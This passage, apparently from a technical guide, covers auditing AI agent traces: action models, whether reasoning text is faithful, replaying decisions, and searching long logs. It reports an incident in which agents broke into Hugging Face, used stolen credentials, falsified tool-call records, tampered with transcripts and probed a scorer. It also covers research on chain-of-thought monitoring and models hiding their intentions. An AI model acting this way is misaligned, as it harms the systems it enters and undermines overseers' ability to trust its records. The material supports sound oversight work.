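For a ticket that can't be returned, a program should check the conditions before the purchase and stop the agent if they aren't met. *PSALM-V* (2025) includes a similar check because its language model proposed actions that broke preconditions stated in its own prompt. A program tests the next five actions against the known preconditions and requests a replacement whenever one fails. *Leveraging Trajectory Graphs for Pre-Execution Error Diagnosis in Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) offers categories for labelling such problems that would fit most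 agents, including "Precondition Not Met", "Repeated Action" and "Incorrect Target". Buying the ticket before reading the rail rules would be "Precondition Not Met", and buying the wrong ticket would be "Incorrect Target". The early purchase in this run doesn't count as "Precondition Not Met", because the requirement to read the airline's rules before buying was in the plan but not in the action model.

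### Learning an action model from traces

If nobody has written an action model, a program can try to reconstruct one from documentation and past runs. *Contract2Tool* (Suresh Babu and Iyer, 2026) did this for 100 invented tools, mostly for calendars, email and files. Language models were given each tool's documentation and records of its use, including what was true before and after each call. They were asked to list the tool's preconditions, effects and level of risk.

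The researchers scored the lists with F1, a measure that is 1 only if a list has no missing or extra items. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 1.00 for preconditions and 0.98 for effects, but its full description was exactly right for only 77% of the tools. Wrong risk labels probably account for most of the difference, since the precondition and effect scores are so high.

The records mattered most where the documentation was imprecise. A calendar search might be documented as returning a list of events, for example, when the next tool needs the identifier of one event. A program that selects the next tool offered the right one at 84.1% of steps using descriptions learned from documentation alone, and at every step when the records were added. These records came mainly from correct solutions to tasks in the same benchmark, so real tools would probably be harder. Suresh Babu and Iyer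 also supplied a fixed list of possible facts. An ordinary trace contains web pages and tool outputs, which someone has to turn into facts such as "train found" before a program can learn from them.

Successful runs show what an action changes, but they reveal its preconditions only gradually. *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (2026) describes a common approach, which is to eliminate any candidate that doesn't fit the observations. For buying the train ticket, it might work like this:

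| Successful purchase | What the agent had done before it | Remaining candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | Found the train, read the rail rules, read the airline rules | All three |
| Run 2 | Found the train, read the rail rules | Finding the train, reading the rail rules |
| Run 3 | Found the train | Finding the train |

A program that learns from successful actions can find out which actions are possible, but not which are careful or permitted. The resulting model correctly describes what the railway's website allows, but it no longer explains the agent's plan well. It has no causal link from s3 to s5, so reading the rail rules would look unnecessary for the purchase.

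Learned models have other typical errors. Some methods assume too few preconditions when the records contain mistakes. Most also assume that an action always has the same effects, so their models can't express that cancelling the ticket returns the €118 only until the day before departure.

A builder can correct some of these errors with examples. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026) uses a language model to repair a flawed action model, with each repair adding or removing one precondition or effect. It can also give the language model test runs that the repaired action model must either allow or block at a particular step. For example, the builder could mark run 3 to be blocked at the purchase, even though the railway accepted the payment. The repair should then restore the rule that the agent must read the rail rules before it buys.

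## Checking whether the agent's stated reasons are its real ones

Comparing a run with its plan can show that the agent bought the ticket too early, but not why. The agent has often given a reason, but it may not be the real one. How reliable it is depends on when the agent gave it and whether anyone has tested it.

### Reasoning text, summaries and later answers

An agent writes reasoning text before it acts, which researchers call a chain of thought, and answers questions later. Some products also show users a summary of the reasoning text. The examples below are for the purchase at s5.

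| Stated reason | Example | What it is evidence of | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text before the action | "The €95 flight can't be refunded, so I'll buy the train ticket." | Which text the model had written when it chose the action | That the text includes everything that affected the choice |
| Summary shown to users | "Comparing refund terms" | The general subject of the reasoning text | The exact reasoning, or anything the summary leaves out |
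| Answer to a later question | "The train was the cheapest refundable option." | An explanation that fits the trace | What produced the action |

Reasoning text is the best evidence of the three because the model takes it as input when generating the action. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tested its influence on two small models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, that had to move unlocked files and leave locked ones alone. The researchers made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, had the model write reasoning for each, and then swapped the reasoning. The models never moved the locked file when they had their original reasoning, but with the reasoning from the unlocked history they moved it in 43 of 114 pairs and 41 of 104, about as often as when the file really was unlocked (45 and 41).

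So the text can steer the action. But when Mouseli and Moayedi edited only the statements about the lock, the action changed in just one pair. The models seem to have followed the text's conclusion about what to do, regardless of the facts given to support it. In a harder version, where the lock changed during the run, swapping the reasoning made little difference to the larger model.

Poker agents can also make decisions that don't follow from their stated reasons. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had three models write their decision on a labelled line before acting. The action contradicted that line in only 0.7% to 1.8% of cases, as expected when both were in the same reply. In a separate run, Claude Haiku 4.5 also wrote down its chances of winning, the odds and the rule it was applying. In a third of the errors that could be classified, its estimates were roughly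 right but its decision broke its own rule, almost always by being too cautious. In one hand, it should have raised under its rule, but it called, citing the hand's "marginal strength".

In the same study, a program that guessed the decision from free text reported contradictions in 22% to 26% of cases, mostly because the text mentioned several options and the program picked the wrong one. Automatic checks avoid this error when the decision is given on its own labelled line.

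A summary of reasoning text can introduce errors of its own, and the reader can't check it without the original. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) says developers have reasons to withhold the original, because competitors could train their own models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information. The paper recommends that developers give qualified outsiders, such as accredited researchers, access to the unsummarised text. A builder who can obtain that text should store it, even if users only see the summary.

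Answers given after the action are the weakest evidence, because the model writes them from whatever is in its prompt at that point, including the outcome. Even an answer given at the moment of decision can miss what drives the action. Mouseli and Moayedi asked their models whether a file was locked and found that the answer and the action depended on different parts of the prompt. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) describes a similar test on agents that search for information. At each recorded decision point, the researchers restored the history and asked the agent whether the latest result was useful. Agents rarely stopped searching just because they had judged their results useless.

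### Changing one input

In the standard test of a stated reason, a researcher changes one input, then checks whether the action changes and whether the stated reason mentions that input.

| | The reason mentions the input | The reason leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| **The action changes** | Consistent with a faithful reason | Something that mattered is missing |
| **The action stays the same** | The reason may cite something that made no difference | No sign of a problem |

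Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), an influential early study, put hints about the answer into models' prompts and checked whether the reasoning text mentioned a hint when the model had used it. According to *Mind the GAP* (2026), it did in fewer than 20% of cases. Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also reports unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions with no hints. Models trained to reason gave unfaithful reasoning less often on those questions, but still did so sometimes.

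In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) ran the test on GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In each scenario, a model was about to launch a system, such as a fraud detector. It could inspect the safety evidence first, usually at a cost, or skip it. It then explained its choice in a few sentences. Tafveez next changed one thing in cases where the model had skipped the evidence. The ranges in the table cover all four models unless it names one.

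| Change | Models now inspected the evidence | Explanation mentioned the change |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection becomes free | 91–100% | 97–100% |
| The possible problem becomes more serious | 79–100% | 84–100% |
| The prompt refers to a named report instead of scattered records | 48–80% | 20–68% |
| The stated chance of a problem rises to 70% | 9–66% (Sonnet 4.6: 30%) | Sonnet 4.6: 92–97% |

The explanations often left out the change of wording, which affected many decisions, yet Sonnet 4.6 nearly always mentioned the probability, which affected few of its own. But a number is easier to mention than a difference in presentation. The rates don't apply to decisions in general, because Tafveez chose cases where a change could matter and had only 25 cases per model for the named report. The models also made a single decision from a written scenario, whereas an agent gathers much of its information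 through tools.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested what happens when information about the user comes from a tool. They asked 15 open-weight models questions where the model could discover the user's preference, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. The same text about the user's views appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result. Among the answers that followed the preference, they counted how often the reasoning stated a decision to adapt to it. For every model, such statements were less common when the text came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They were also less common when the model had to infer the preference from raw material, such as emails, than when it had a summary.

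Instructions did not reliably help. Asking the models to say where their information came from narrowed the gap for seven models and widened it for four. For four of those seven, the gap narrowed because more answers followed a preference from the user's message without the model mentioning the preference in its reasoning. Telling the models that a monitor would read their reasoning changed little.

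The study covers written opinions, and the researchers inserted the tool calls themselves, so the rates may differ for an agent that makes purchases. But the travel agent could easily have the same problem. For example, it might search the user's email for the meeting time and find a complaint about flying. If the complaint leads it to choose the train, the reasoning text is less likely to mention it than if the user had written it in the request. A reader should therefore check what the tools returned as well as the stated reason.

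### Other tests

Changing an input doesn't detect every kind of unfaithful reasoning. Davies and Bearman describe three kinds and a test for each:

- **The model had already settled on its answer.** Changing an input can reveal that the text leaves out what decided it.
- **Writing the text helps the model compute, but the words don't describe the computation.** Researchers alter the text and check whether the model's performance drops as expected.
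- **The wording contains hidden information.** Researchers paraphrase the text and check whether performance drops even though the apparent meaning is the same.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ask instead how useful an explanation is. If it describes how a model decides, it should help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. They had other models make such predictions with and without the explanation, and measured how much of the possible improvement it delivered:

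```
gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)
```

If predictions were right 75% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the explanation would reduce errors by 20% (0.05 / 0.25). Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, such as patients whose records differed in one or two details, this reduction was between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that an outsider lacks.

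But 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue into four men or swerve into four women. It chose to continue and cited a principle of not intervening. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve.

An operator can use this kind of self-knowledge without trusting it, by asking the agent what change would have led it to choose differently and then testing the answer. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that models' success rate at naming such changes rises by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

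### Replaying a single decision

These studies measure how models behave across many cases, but an operator usually wants to know about one action. The operator can apply the standard test to a single decision by replaying s5 with the €95 flight made refundable, as in the section on recording steps. They restore the prompt from just before s5, run the original and the changed copy 20 times each, and compare how often the model chooses the train.

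*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) uses the same design to find out why agents fail. It keeps the earlier steps fixed because a rerun of the whole task may go differently for unrelated reasons. If the model needs to call more tools before it decides, the operator must also restore those tools' state, as *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) does with a saved snapshot.

The restored prompt must not include the reasoning text for s5, because the model would probably act on its old conclusion, as the file agents did with swapped reasoning. Earlier notes can cause the same problem. If the agent wrote "the €95 flight is not refundable" after s4, the operator has to correct that note in the changed version too. If the note exists only in encrypted form, as Codex's reasoning does, the operator can't edit it and may have to remove it from both versions.

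The invented results for the travel task are:

| €95 flight in the prompt | Train chosen | Train not chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Not refundable, as recorded | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Refundable | 3 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

The share of runs in which the model chose the train fell from 90% to 15%. If the refund terms made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance only about three times in a million. The exact rates are less certain, since with 20 runs each, the true figures could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97% and from 5% to 36%. Still, the operator can conclude that the airline's refund terms strongly affect the model's choice in this situation, which rules out the suspicion that the model always settles on the train as soon as it sees the results of s1.

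The replay doesn't prove that the refund terms decided the original run. The model still chose the train in 3 of 20 runs when the flight was both cheaper and refundable, so the terms may have made no difference in the original run either. Nobody can repeat that run exactly, because the trace usually doesn't include the model's random choices.

The results also don't show how the model used the terms. It may have compared all three options with the user's conditions, or it may avoid non-refundable tickets whether or not the user minds. Another replay could distinguish these explanations by keeping the flight the same and removing the user's request for a refundable ticket. If the model still avoided the flight, it would not be following the user's conditions.

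To test the stated reason as well, the operator can read the new reasoning texts and count how many mention the refund terms. If the model's choice depends on the refund terms but its reasoning rarely mentions them, the reasoning is a poor guide to this decision. A replay like this takes 40 model calls, so it is best kept for disputed cases, like the removal tests for citations.

### Should anyone rely on reasoning text?

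Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call the ability to monitor reasoning text a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) sets out the argument. Models reason in ordinary language, so a monitor can look for signs that they intend to misbehave, and they need that reasoning for hard enough tasks. But changes in training or design could take away this ability to monitor them. Davies and Bearman add that penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning may teach it to hide its intentions without changing its behaviour.

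There is good evidence that reasoning text is useful. Mouseli and Moayedi's smaller model broke the rule about locked files in 22.8% of attempts without reasoning and about 2% with it. Filler text of the same length did not have this effect. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI thinks its monitor of reasoning text would probably have caught the agents in the Hugging Face incident if the monitor had been running.

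Sceptics object that text can be useful without being an explanation. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) cites research by Barez and colleagues to argue that an agent's plans and its reasons for using tools may be plausible justifications that did not determine what it did. Gema and colleagues found that reasoning text may add little even for a monitor. GPT-5.6 Luna had to detect answers tailored to the user's preference. Having the reasoning text improved its performance only slightly when the preference came from the user's message, and not clearly when the preference came from a tool.

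Much of the disagreement is about what the reasoning text is for. A monitor that catches six cases of misconduct in ten is worth running, because some of them would otherwise go unnoticed. A user who asks why the agent bought a particular ticket needs the right answer for that ticket, and a reason that is right six times in ten could easily mislead them. There are therefore strong reasons to preserve reasoning text and strong reasons not to present it as the explanation of an action. The balance may also change with each new model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published in September, reports that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

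### Showing stated reasons to users

An interface can show a stated reason without endorsing it. For s5, it might look like this:

```
s5  BUY TRAIN TICKET

RECORDED
Action            Bought the train ticket for €118 (confirmation d5)
In the prompt     Request, trains (d1), flights (d2), rail rules (d3),
                  airline rules (d4)

REASON GIVEN BY THE AGENT, written before the purchase, not tested
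"The €95 flight can't be refunded, so I'll buy the train ticket."
Related record    Airline rules (d4): "€95 fare: no refunds"
```

**A label should identify the reason as the agent's own statement.** A heading such as "Why the agent chose the train" presents the reason as established. The label should also show whether the text is original reasoning, a summary or a later answer, and whether anyone has tested it with a replay.

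Showing the recorded inputs beside the agent's stated reason lets the reader check whether the airline's rules really exclude a refund. This only checks whether the reason is true. A true reason may have played no part in the choice, just as a correct citation may point to a source the model never used. The list of inputs should include everything the tools returned, because the stated reason may leave out something that mattered, such as the complaint about flying.

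**A stated reason should not replace the log.** If the agent writes "I checked the airline's rules", the interface should show that step only if the harness recorded the call. A program can do much of this checking without reading the agent's reasoning. The one in *From Evidence to Action* (2026) uses the recorded run to verify that the agent made the required enquiries, used the right tools and arguments, and caused the expected changes. Such a check needs a log the agent can't write to, because agents have falsified records of tool calls. If the agent gave no reason at the time, the interface should leave the reason field empty, because a reason generated later would look like part of the record.

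## Finding what matters in a very long trace

An operator has to choose a step to examine before replaying a decision or testing a stated reason. The travel task has six steps, so the choice is easy. In a trace with thousands of steps, the few that matter can be hard to find, and an investigator may miss one without noticing.

### How Hugging Face reconstructed the intrusion

After the intrusion of July 2026, Hugging Face had to work out what OpenAI's agents had done on its systems. It recovered about 17,600 actions from four and a half days and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters, according to the summary of its technical account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

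While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from an outside company's computer that they had used as a base. It then matched the actions in those logs with records from its own platform. The reconstruction has gaps because Hugging Face didn't retrieve all the agents' logs and could decipher most, but not all, of the encrypted content. The figure of 17,600 counts only recovered actions, so the true number may be higher.

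Hugging Face used language models for much of the reading. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), analysis agents went through the whole action log, built a timeline, listed the credentials the intruders had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days, but the disclosure gives no error rate.

Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, but their providers' safety filters blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run on their own machines. Running the model itself also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises others to choose and test such a model before an incident. Wijk and colleagues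 ran into similar filters when they investigated the same incident with an OpenAI model, but OpenAI could switch the filters off for them.

Other investigators have since added to the public account. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* (2026), written by a security vendor, describes 544 files and other items that the agents left in two public repositories, covering less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published in September, used only public evidence and reports many behaviours that were not publicly known before, though Hugging Face may have known about some of them and left them out.

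The investigators also disagree about the motive. Hugging Face infers in its summary that the intruder wanted to steal the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning text, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. A complete list of actions might not have settled the disagreement.

### Why random reading fails

At one action a minute, reading 17,600 actions takes 293 hours, or about seven weeks of eight-hour working days. The agents acted at almost three times that pace. Clustering gives limited help because the average cluster has fewer than three actions. At a minute per cluster, the reading would still take more than two working weeks.

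Reading a random sample is quicker, but it probably won't find anything rare. Suppose that five of the 17,600 actions were harmful and an investigator reads 500 at random:

```
chance of missing all five
    = (17,100 / 17,600) × (17,099 / 17,599) × ... × (17,096 / 17,596)
    ≈ 0.87
```

The investigator would have to read about 7,900 actions to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five, and about 17,400, nearly the whole log, to have the same chance of finding all five.

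A random sample also concentrates on the busiest periods. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) gives 7,677 actions for 11 July but 1,130 for 13 July, the day it associates with clean-up. On average, a random sample of 500 would include 218 actions from 11 July and 32 from 13 July. An investigator studying how the agents covered their tracks should sample each day separately.

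### A search procedure

A better search starts with the steps that could have done harm:

1. **Filter by consequence.** Select the steps that changed something outside the agent, such as writes, deletions, payments and messages sent.
2. **Cluster.** Group steps that are nearly identical, so that 400 failed attempts to open the same page need only one explanation.
3. **Label and rank.** Have a model label each step or cluster and rate its importance against written criteria, citing the steps it relied on.
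4. **Open the cited steps.** Read the raw record, not just the model's description of it.
5. **Sample the rest.** Read a random selection of what the model ranked low and what the filter removed.
6. **Report the miss rate.** Estimate what share of the harmful steps the search failed to find.

In the travel task, the filter would select the purchase at s5. If the ticket turned out not to be refundable, the cause might be that the agent misread the rules it opened at s3, a step the filter would miss because it changed nothing outside the agent. The filter finds where the damage happened, and the investigator has to follow the links in the provenance graph back to the cause.

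An agent can also do harm just by reading data. The agents that broke into Hugging Face opened five customer datasets, and a filter that selected only writes would have left out those steps. The filter should also select any step that reads passwords, private messages or other confidential data.

The invented figures below show how to estimate the miss rate.

```
Ranked high    600 actions, all read                 40 harmful
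Ranked low     17,000 actions, 500 read at random     1 harmful

Estimated harmful actions ranked low    17,000 × 1/500 = 34
Estimated miss rate                     34 / (40 + 34) = 46%
```

Finding one harmful action in a sample of 500 from the low-ranked group suggests that the search missed almost half of all harmful actions. This estimate is very uncertain. The low-ranked group could plausibly contain anywhere from one to about 190 harmful actions, which puts the miss rate between 2% and 83%. Even if the sample had contained none, the group could still contain about 100. An investigator should therefore report the range and the sample size along with the estimate.

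A larger sample narrows the range slowly, so it is better to read more of the actions where a miss would matter most. If 900 of the low-ranked actions were payments or deletions, one person reading one a minute could read them all in 15 hours.

### Starting with simple counts

Some problems are visible before anyone uses a model. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, analysed 6,390 transcripts from its own evaluations, in which nine models each attempted 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times. The researchers wanted to know whether the success rates reflected the models' actual abilities.

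They first read some failed attempts at ten of the tasks and noted anything odd. Then they counted messages and tool calls across all the transcripts. About 30% of one model's transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in those transcripts were refusals. It usually entered the refusals with the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Its success rate was therefore a poor measure of its ability, since it hadn't really attempted almost a third of the tasks.

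This fault was common enough to find by reading transcripts at random. If 30% of a model's transcripts have a fault, someone who reads ten at random has only about a 3% chance of missing it. A keyword search for a standard refusal phrase confirmed the problem and found the same phrase in 10% of another model's transcripts.

When the wording was harder to predict, UK AISI used GPT-4.1 to check messages for a given statement, such as a claim that the task was impossible. The researchers first gave the model whole transcripts but got more reliable results with one message at a time. Scanning 90 failed attempts for one statement cost about £30. At that rate, scanning all 6,390 transcripts would cost about £2,100 per statement, or somewhat less if the successful attempts were shorter.

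A scan of single messages can't find a fault that depends on several of them. If the travel agent paid before reading the airline's rules, both messages could look normal on their own. A program that compares the order of the steps with the plan would catch the mistake. UK AISI's scan also left out the models' reasoning, and the researchers only spot-checked its results. They recommend proper statistical validation and checking the same finding with several methods.

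### Searching 1,300 transcripts with a model

Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far longer than UK AISI's, and spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. Most of the analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model.

The investigators searched the full set 12 times, each time for a different behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face, deceiving people or trying to alert them. For each portion of a transcript, Sol listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. An analysis agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of others, including some from every subcategory. It looked up the context in the transcripts and wrote a report. The investigators read selected passages themselves.

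The search results depended heavily on what the investigators asked for. An early search for deception missed the falsified tool calls, which the investigators found during follow-up work. They then searched specifically for tampering, but even that search missed some cases, including one by the agent that had set up the agents' message board. The share of agents with an interest in tampering was at least 20% under a narrow definition and around 50% under looser ones. In the search for agents that considered alerting a person, only three to six of the ten results were real examples.

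A second OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, sorted the agents' messages by project. It couldn't reliably separate messages about altering transcripts from messages about tricking the scorer, so Wijk and colleagues merged the two categories in their charts. This was sensible, since separate figures would have looked more precise than they were.

The investigators still had a lot to read when they used a model, because the analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages. These pages were often hard to understand and often didn't highlight the most important findings. For three of the 12 searches, the investigators had no time to use much of the final analysis. Short summaries with a link from each sentence to the steps it describes would have made checking easier.

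A search can't find an action that isn't in the transcripts, so the investigators also tested whether their set was complete. They took 100 random messages from the message board and looked for the agents that had written them. In an early set of about 285 transcripts, their analysis agent found the writers of only three of the 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI later searched the same transcripts more carefully and found the writers of six. Both results suggested that most of the activity was missing, and OpenAI supplied a much larger set. The first search had also missed some writers who were in the transcripts, which shows that a failed search doesn't prove that something is absent.

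### Naming the agent and naming the step

Investigators often want to know where a fault began, and a model can locate that point with varying precision. Suppose a second agent handles the flights in the travel task. It misreads the airline's rules at s4 and reports that the €95 flight is refundable, so the first agent buys that flight at s5.

| Answer | Correct? | What the operator learns |
|---|---|---|
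| The second agent | Yes | Which agent's instructions and tools to check |
| The second agent, at s2 | Right agent, wrong step | To open the flight search, which had no errors |
| The second agent, at s4 | Yes | To compare the airline's rules with the agent's report |

Naming the right agent is much easier than naming the right step. A random guess between two agents is right half the time, while a guess among six steps is right one time in six, and among 300 steps, one time in 300. A model can therefore score well at naming agents without being much help to someone who needs to find the right step.

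Which step counts as the fault can also depend on the definition. The misreading happened at s4, the money was spent at s5, and the false claim reached the user at s6. A test of fault-finding models has to specify which of these is the right answer. One reasonable rule is to choose the earliest step whose correction would have prevented the bad outcome. An operator can check whether s4 meets this rule by correcting what the second agent reported after it and replaying the first agent's decision.

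The message test shows a similar gap. In the final set of transcripts, Wijk and colleagues traced 93 of the 100 messages to the exact tool call that wrote them. For another six, they identified the agent but not the action, mostly because that part of the transcript was missing. This was easier than finding a fault, because the analysis agent already had the text it was looking for, whereas a model looking for a fault must first recognise that something is wrong.

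### Relying on the developer's own model

GPT-5.6 Sol was an awkward choice of analyst because its developer was the company under investigation and about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on Sol itself. Wijk and colleagues "cannot rule out" that it lied or deliberately misled them. They also say that reading the transcripts may have made it more likely to side with the other agents. They noticed no lies, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed any.

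The investigators found that Sol often accepted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to private Hugging Face code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. Sol's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first account had, if anything, made the behaviour sound too serious, because other agents had approved the change.

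The analysis agents also made ordinary mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. But nobody could have read that much text in six days, so the realistic alternative was a much smaller investigation.

Hugging Face avoided this conflict of interest partly by chance. When it began its analysis, it didn't know which model the intruders were using. If the commercial models' filters had allowed the work, Hugging Face might have relied on a model from the company whose agents had attacked it.

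### Testing the analysing model

An operator can test how well the model finds faults by planting some in copies of traces and counting how many it finds. In the travel task, these could include a second payment, a refund deadline that differs from the saved rules, or a page that failed to load but gave no error message. If the model finds 40 of 50 planted faults, its detection rate for faults of that kind is probably between 67% and 89%. The operator should also run the model on traces without known faults to see how often it raises false alarms.

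Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones. Wijk and colleagues had a similar problem when they tested their method for reconstructing when actions happened. They hid about 139,000 known times and estimated each from the times around it. The median error was 12 seconds, but known times tend to occur close together, which made most of the test easy. In stretches with few known times, one estimate was off by about nine hours. An operator who plants faults should therefore include some difficult ones, such as a fault that is visible only when the reader compares two distant steps.

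**Agreement with human readers.** People and the model can label the same steps independently, but the plain percentage of matching labels is misleading when faults are rare. Suppose a person marks 10 of 1,000 steps as harmful. A model that marks none agrees with the person on 99% of the steps. So does a model that marks 10 steps and gets five of them right. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for agreement by chance:

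```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

marks none             (0.990 − 0.990)  / (1 − 0.990)   =  0
marks 10, five right   (0.990 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802)  ≈  0.49
```

People make mistakes too, so at least two should label the steps before anyone treats their labels as correct. How often they agree also shows how clear the criteria are.

**A second model from another developer.** A second copy of the same model probably has the same blind spots, as Sol's second opinion on the malicious change suggests. A different developer's model is more likely to make different mistakes and has less reason to protect the agents. Wijk and colleagues used two models for the analyses they describe in most detail, but both came from OpenAI. Using an outside model might have required special permission, since OpenAI treats some of the reasoning text as intellectual property.

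The overlap between two models also gives a rough estimate of what both missed. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate the size of animal populations. Suppose model A finds 40 harmful steps, model B finds 35, and 28 are on both lists:

```
found by at least one model    40 + 35 − 28 = 47
estimated total                40 × 35 / 28 = 50
estimated missed by both       50 − 47      =  3
```

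The calculation assumes that the models' misses are independent. If both find the obvious faults and overlook the subtle ones, the overlap will be large and the estimate too low. The operator can test this assumption by planting a known number of faults and counting how many both models miss.

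## Testing whether people catch errors with the trace

Builders can use planted faults to test people as well as models. They show users finished tasks, some of which the agent got wrong, and ask whether each result is correct. Few of the displays described so far have been tested this way. The Atlas study relied mainly on participants' ratings, and participants in the AgentGUI study were told what to look for.

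### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found | Wrong results the user rejects, out of all wrong results | Finding errors is the purpose of the review |
| Correct results rejected | Correct results the user rejects, out of all correct results | A user who rejects everything finds every error |
| Time | Minutes from opening the result to deciding | A review that takes longer than the task saves nothing |
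| Confidence when wrong | Average confidence in the wrong results the user accepts | A confident user is unlikely to look again |

Accepting a wrong result from an AI system is called over-reliance, and its rate is the share of wrong results that people accept.

Overall accuracy can hide a failure to catch errors when errors are rare, because a user who accepts every answer is usually right. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave groups of 25 people a model's answers to hard science and maths questions. Half the answers were wrong, and the participants couldn't easily check them. The shares below follow from the paper's figures.

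| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| The model's reasoning text | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Reasoning text and two-sided arguments gave the same accuracy, but only the arguments reduced over-reliance. The paper also says that reasoning text raised false trust, which it defines as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. However, its results show that false trust fell from 47.3% to 41.9%. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the differences in over-reliance could be due to chance.

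Ease of use and reported trust are poor substitutes for these measures. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted faults in models' reasoning and found that higher trust was associated with lower detection of those faults. In the study of conversational plan explanations, people found the language model interface more helpful than templates but scored no better with it.

### Errors that people missed while watching

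Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies at Microsoft, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants worked with the web agent Magentic-UI on three tasks at once. They could watch its browser, read its log and step in at any time.

| Task | Wrong final results |
|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart | 1 of 9 |
| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
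| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

The wrong pizza order was the one described earlier, in which the participant believed the log even though the browser cart held fewer items.

In the aquarium task, the agent tried six times to find the child price, failed, and made an estimate. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Some participants also saw a warning sign and carried on. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

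These are failures of the person and the agent together, so they don't show what share of errors people miss. Nobody worked without the log, so the study can't show whether the log helped.

### Flowchart, citations or specification

The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished run. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A citation view explained the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. A specification listed the task's requirements, with a tick beside each one the agent had met. It also listed the agent's assumptions, such as that a museum member would not bring guests.

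In each view, participants judged three runs, two of which were wrong. The full log was always available. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| View | Errors found | Correct results accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

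People caught errors best with the specification, but each view had its own tasks, so the errors in the specification's tasks may have been easier to find. People also spent longer with it and turned to the full log more often (eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations). Some of its advantage may come from this extra checking.

Participants liked the specification best overall, but the eight who also ranked the displays by how well they helped with checking put the ordinary log first because of its detail. The next study tested that log.

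### A checklist linked to the log

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full log. Readers could click a requirement or assumption to go to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four runs with this display and four with the ordinary log. Half the results were wrong. Participants could use a web browser and had about five minutes per run.

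| | Ordinary log | Log with checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct results rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when the user found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
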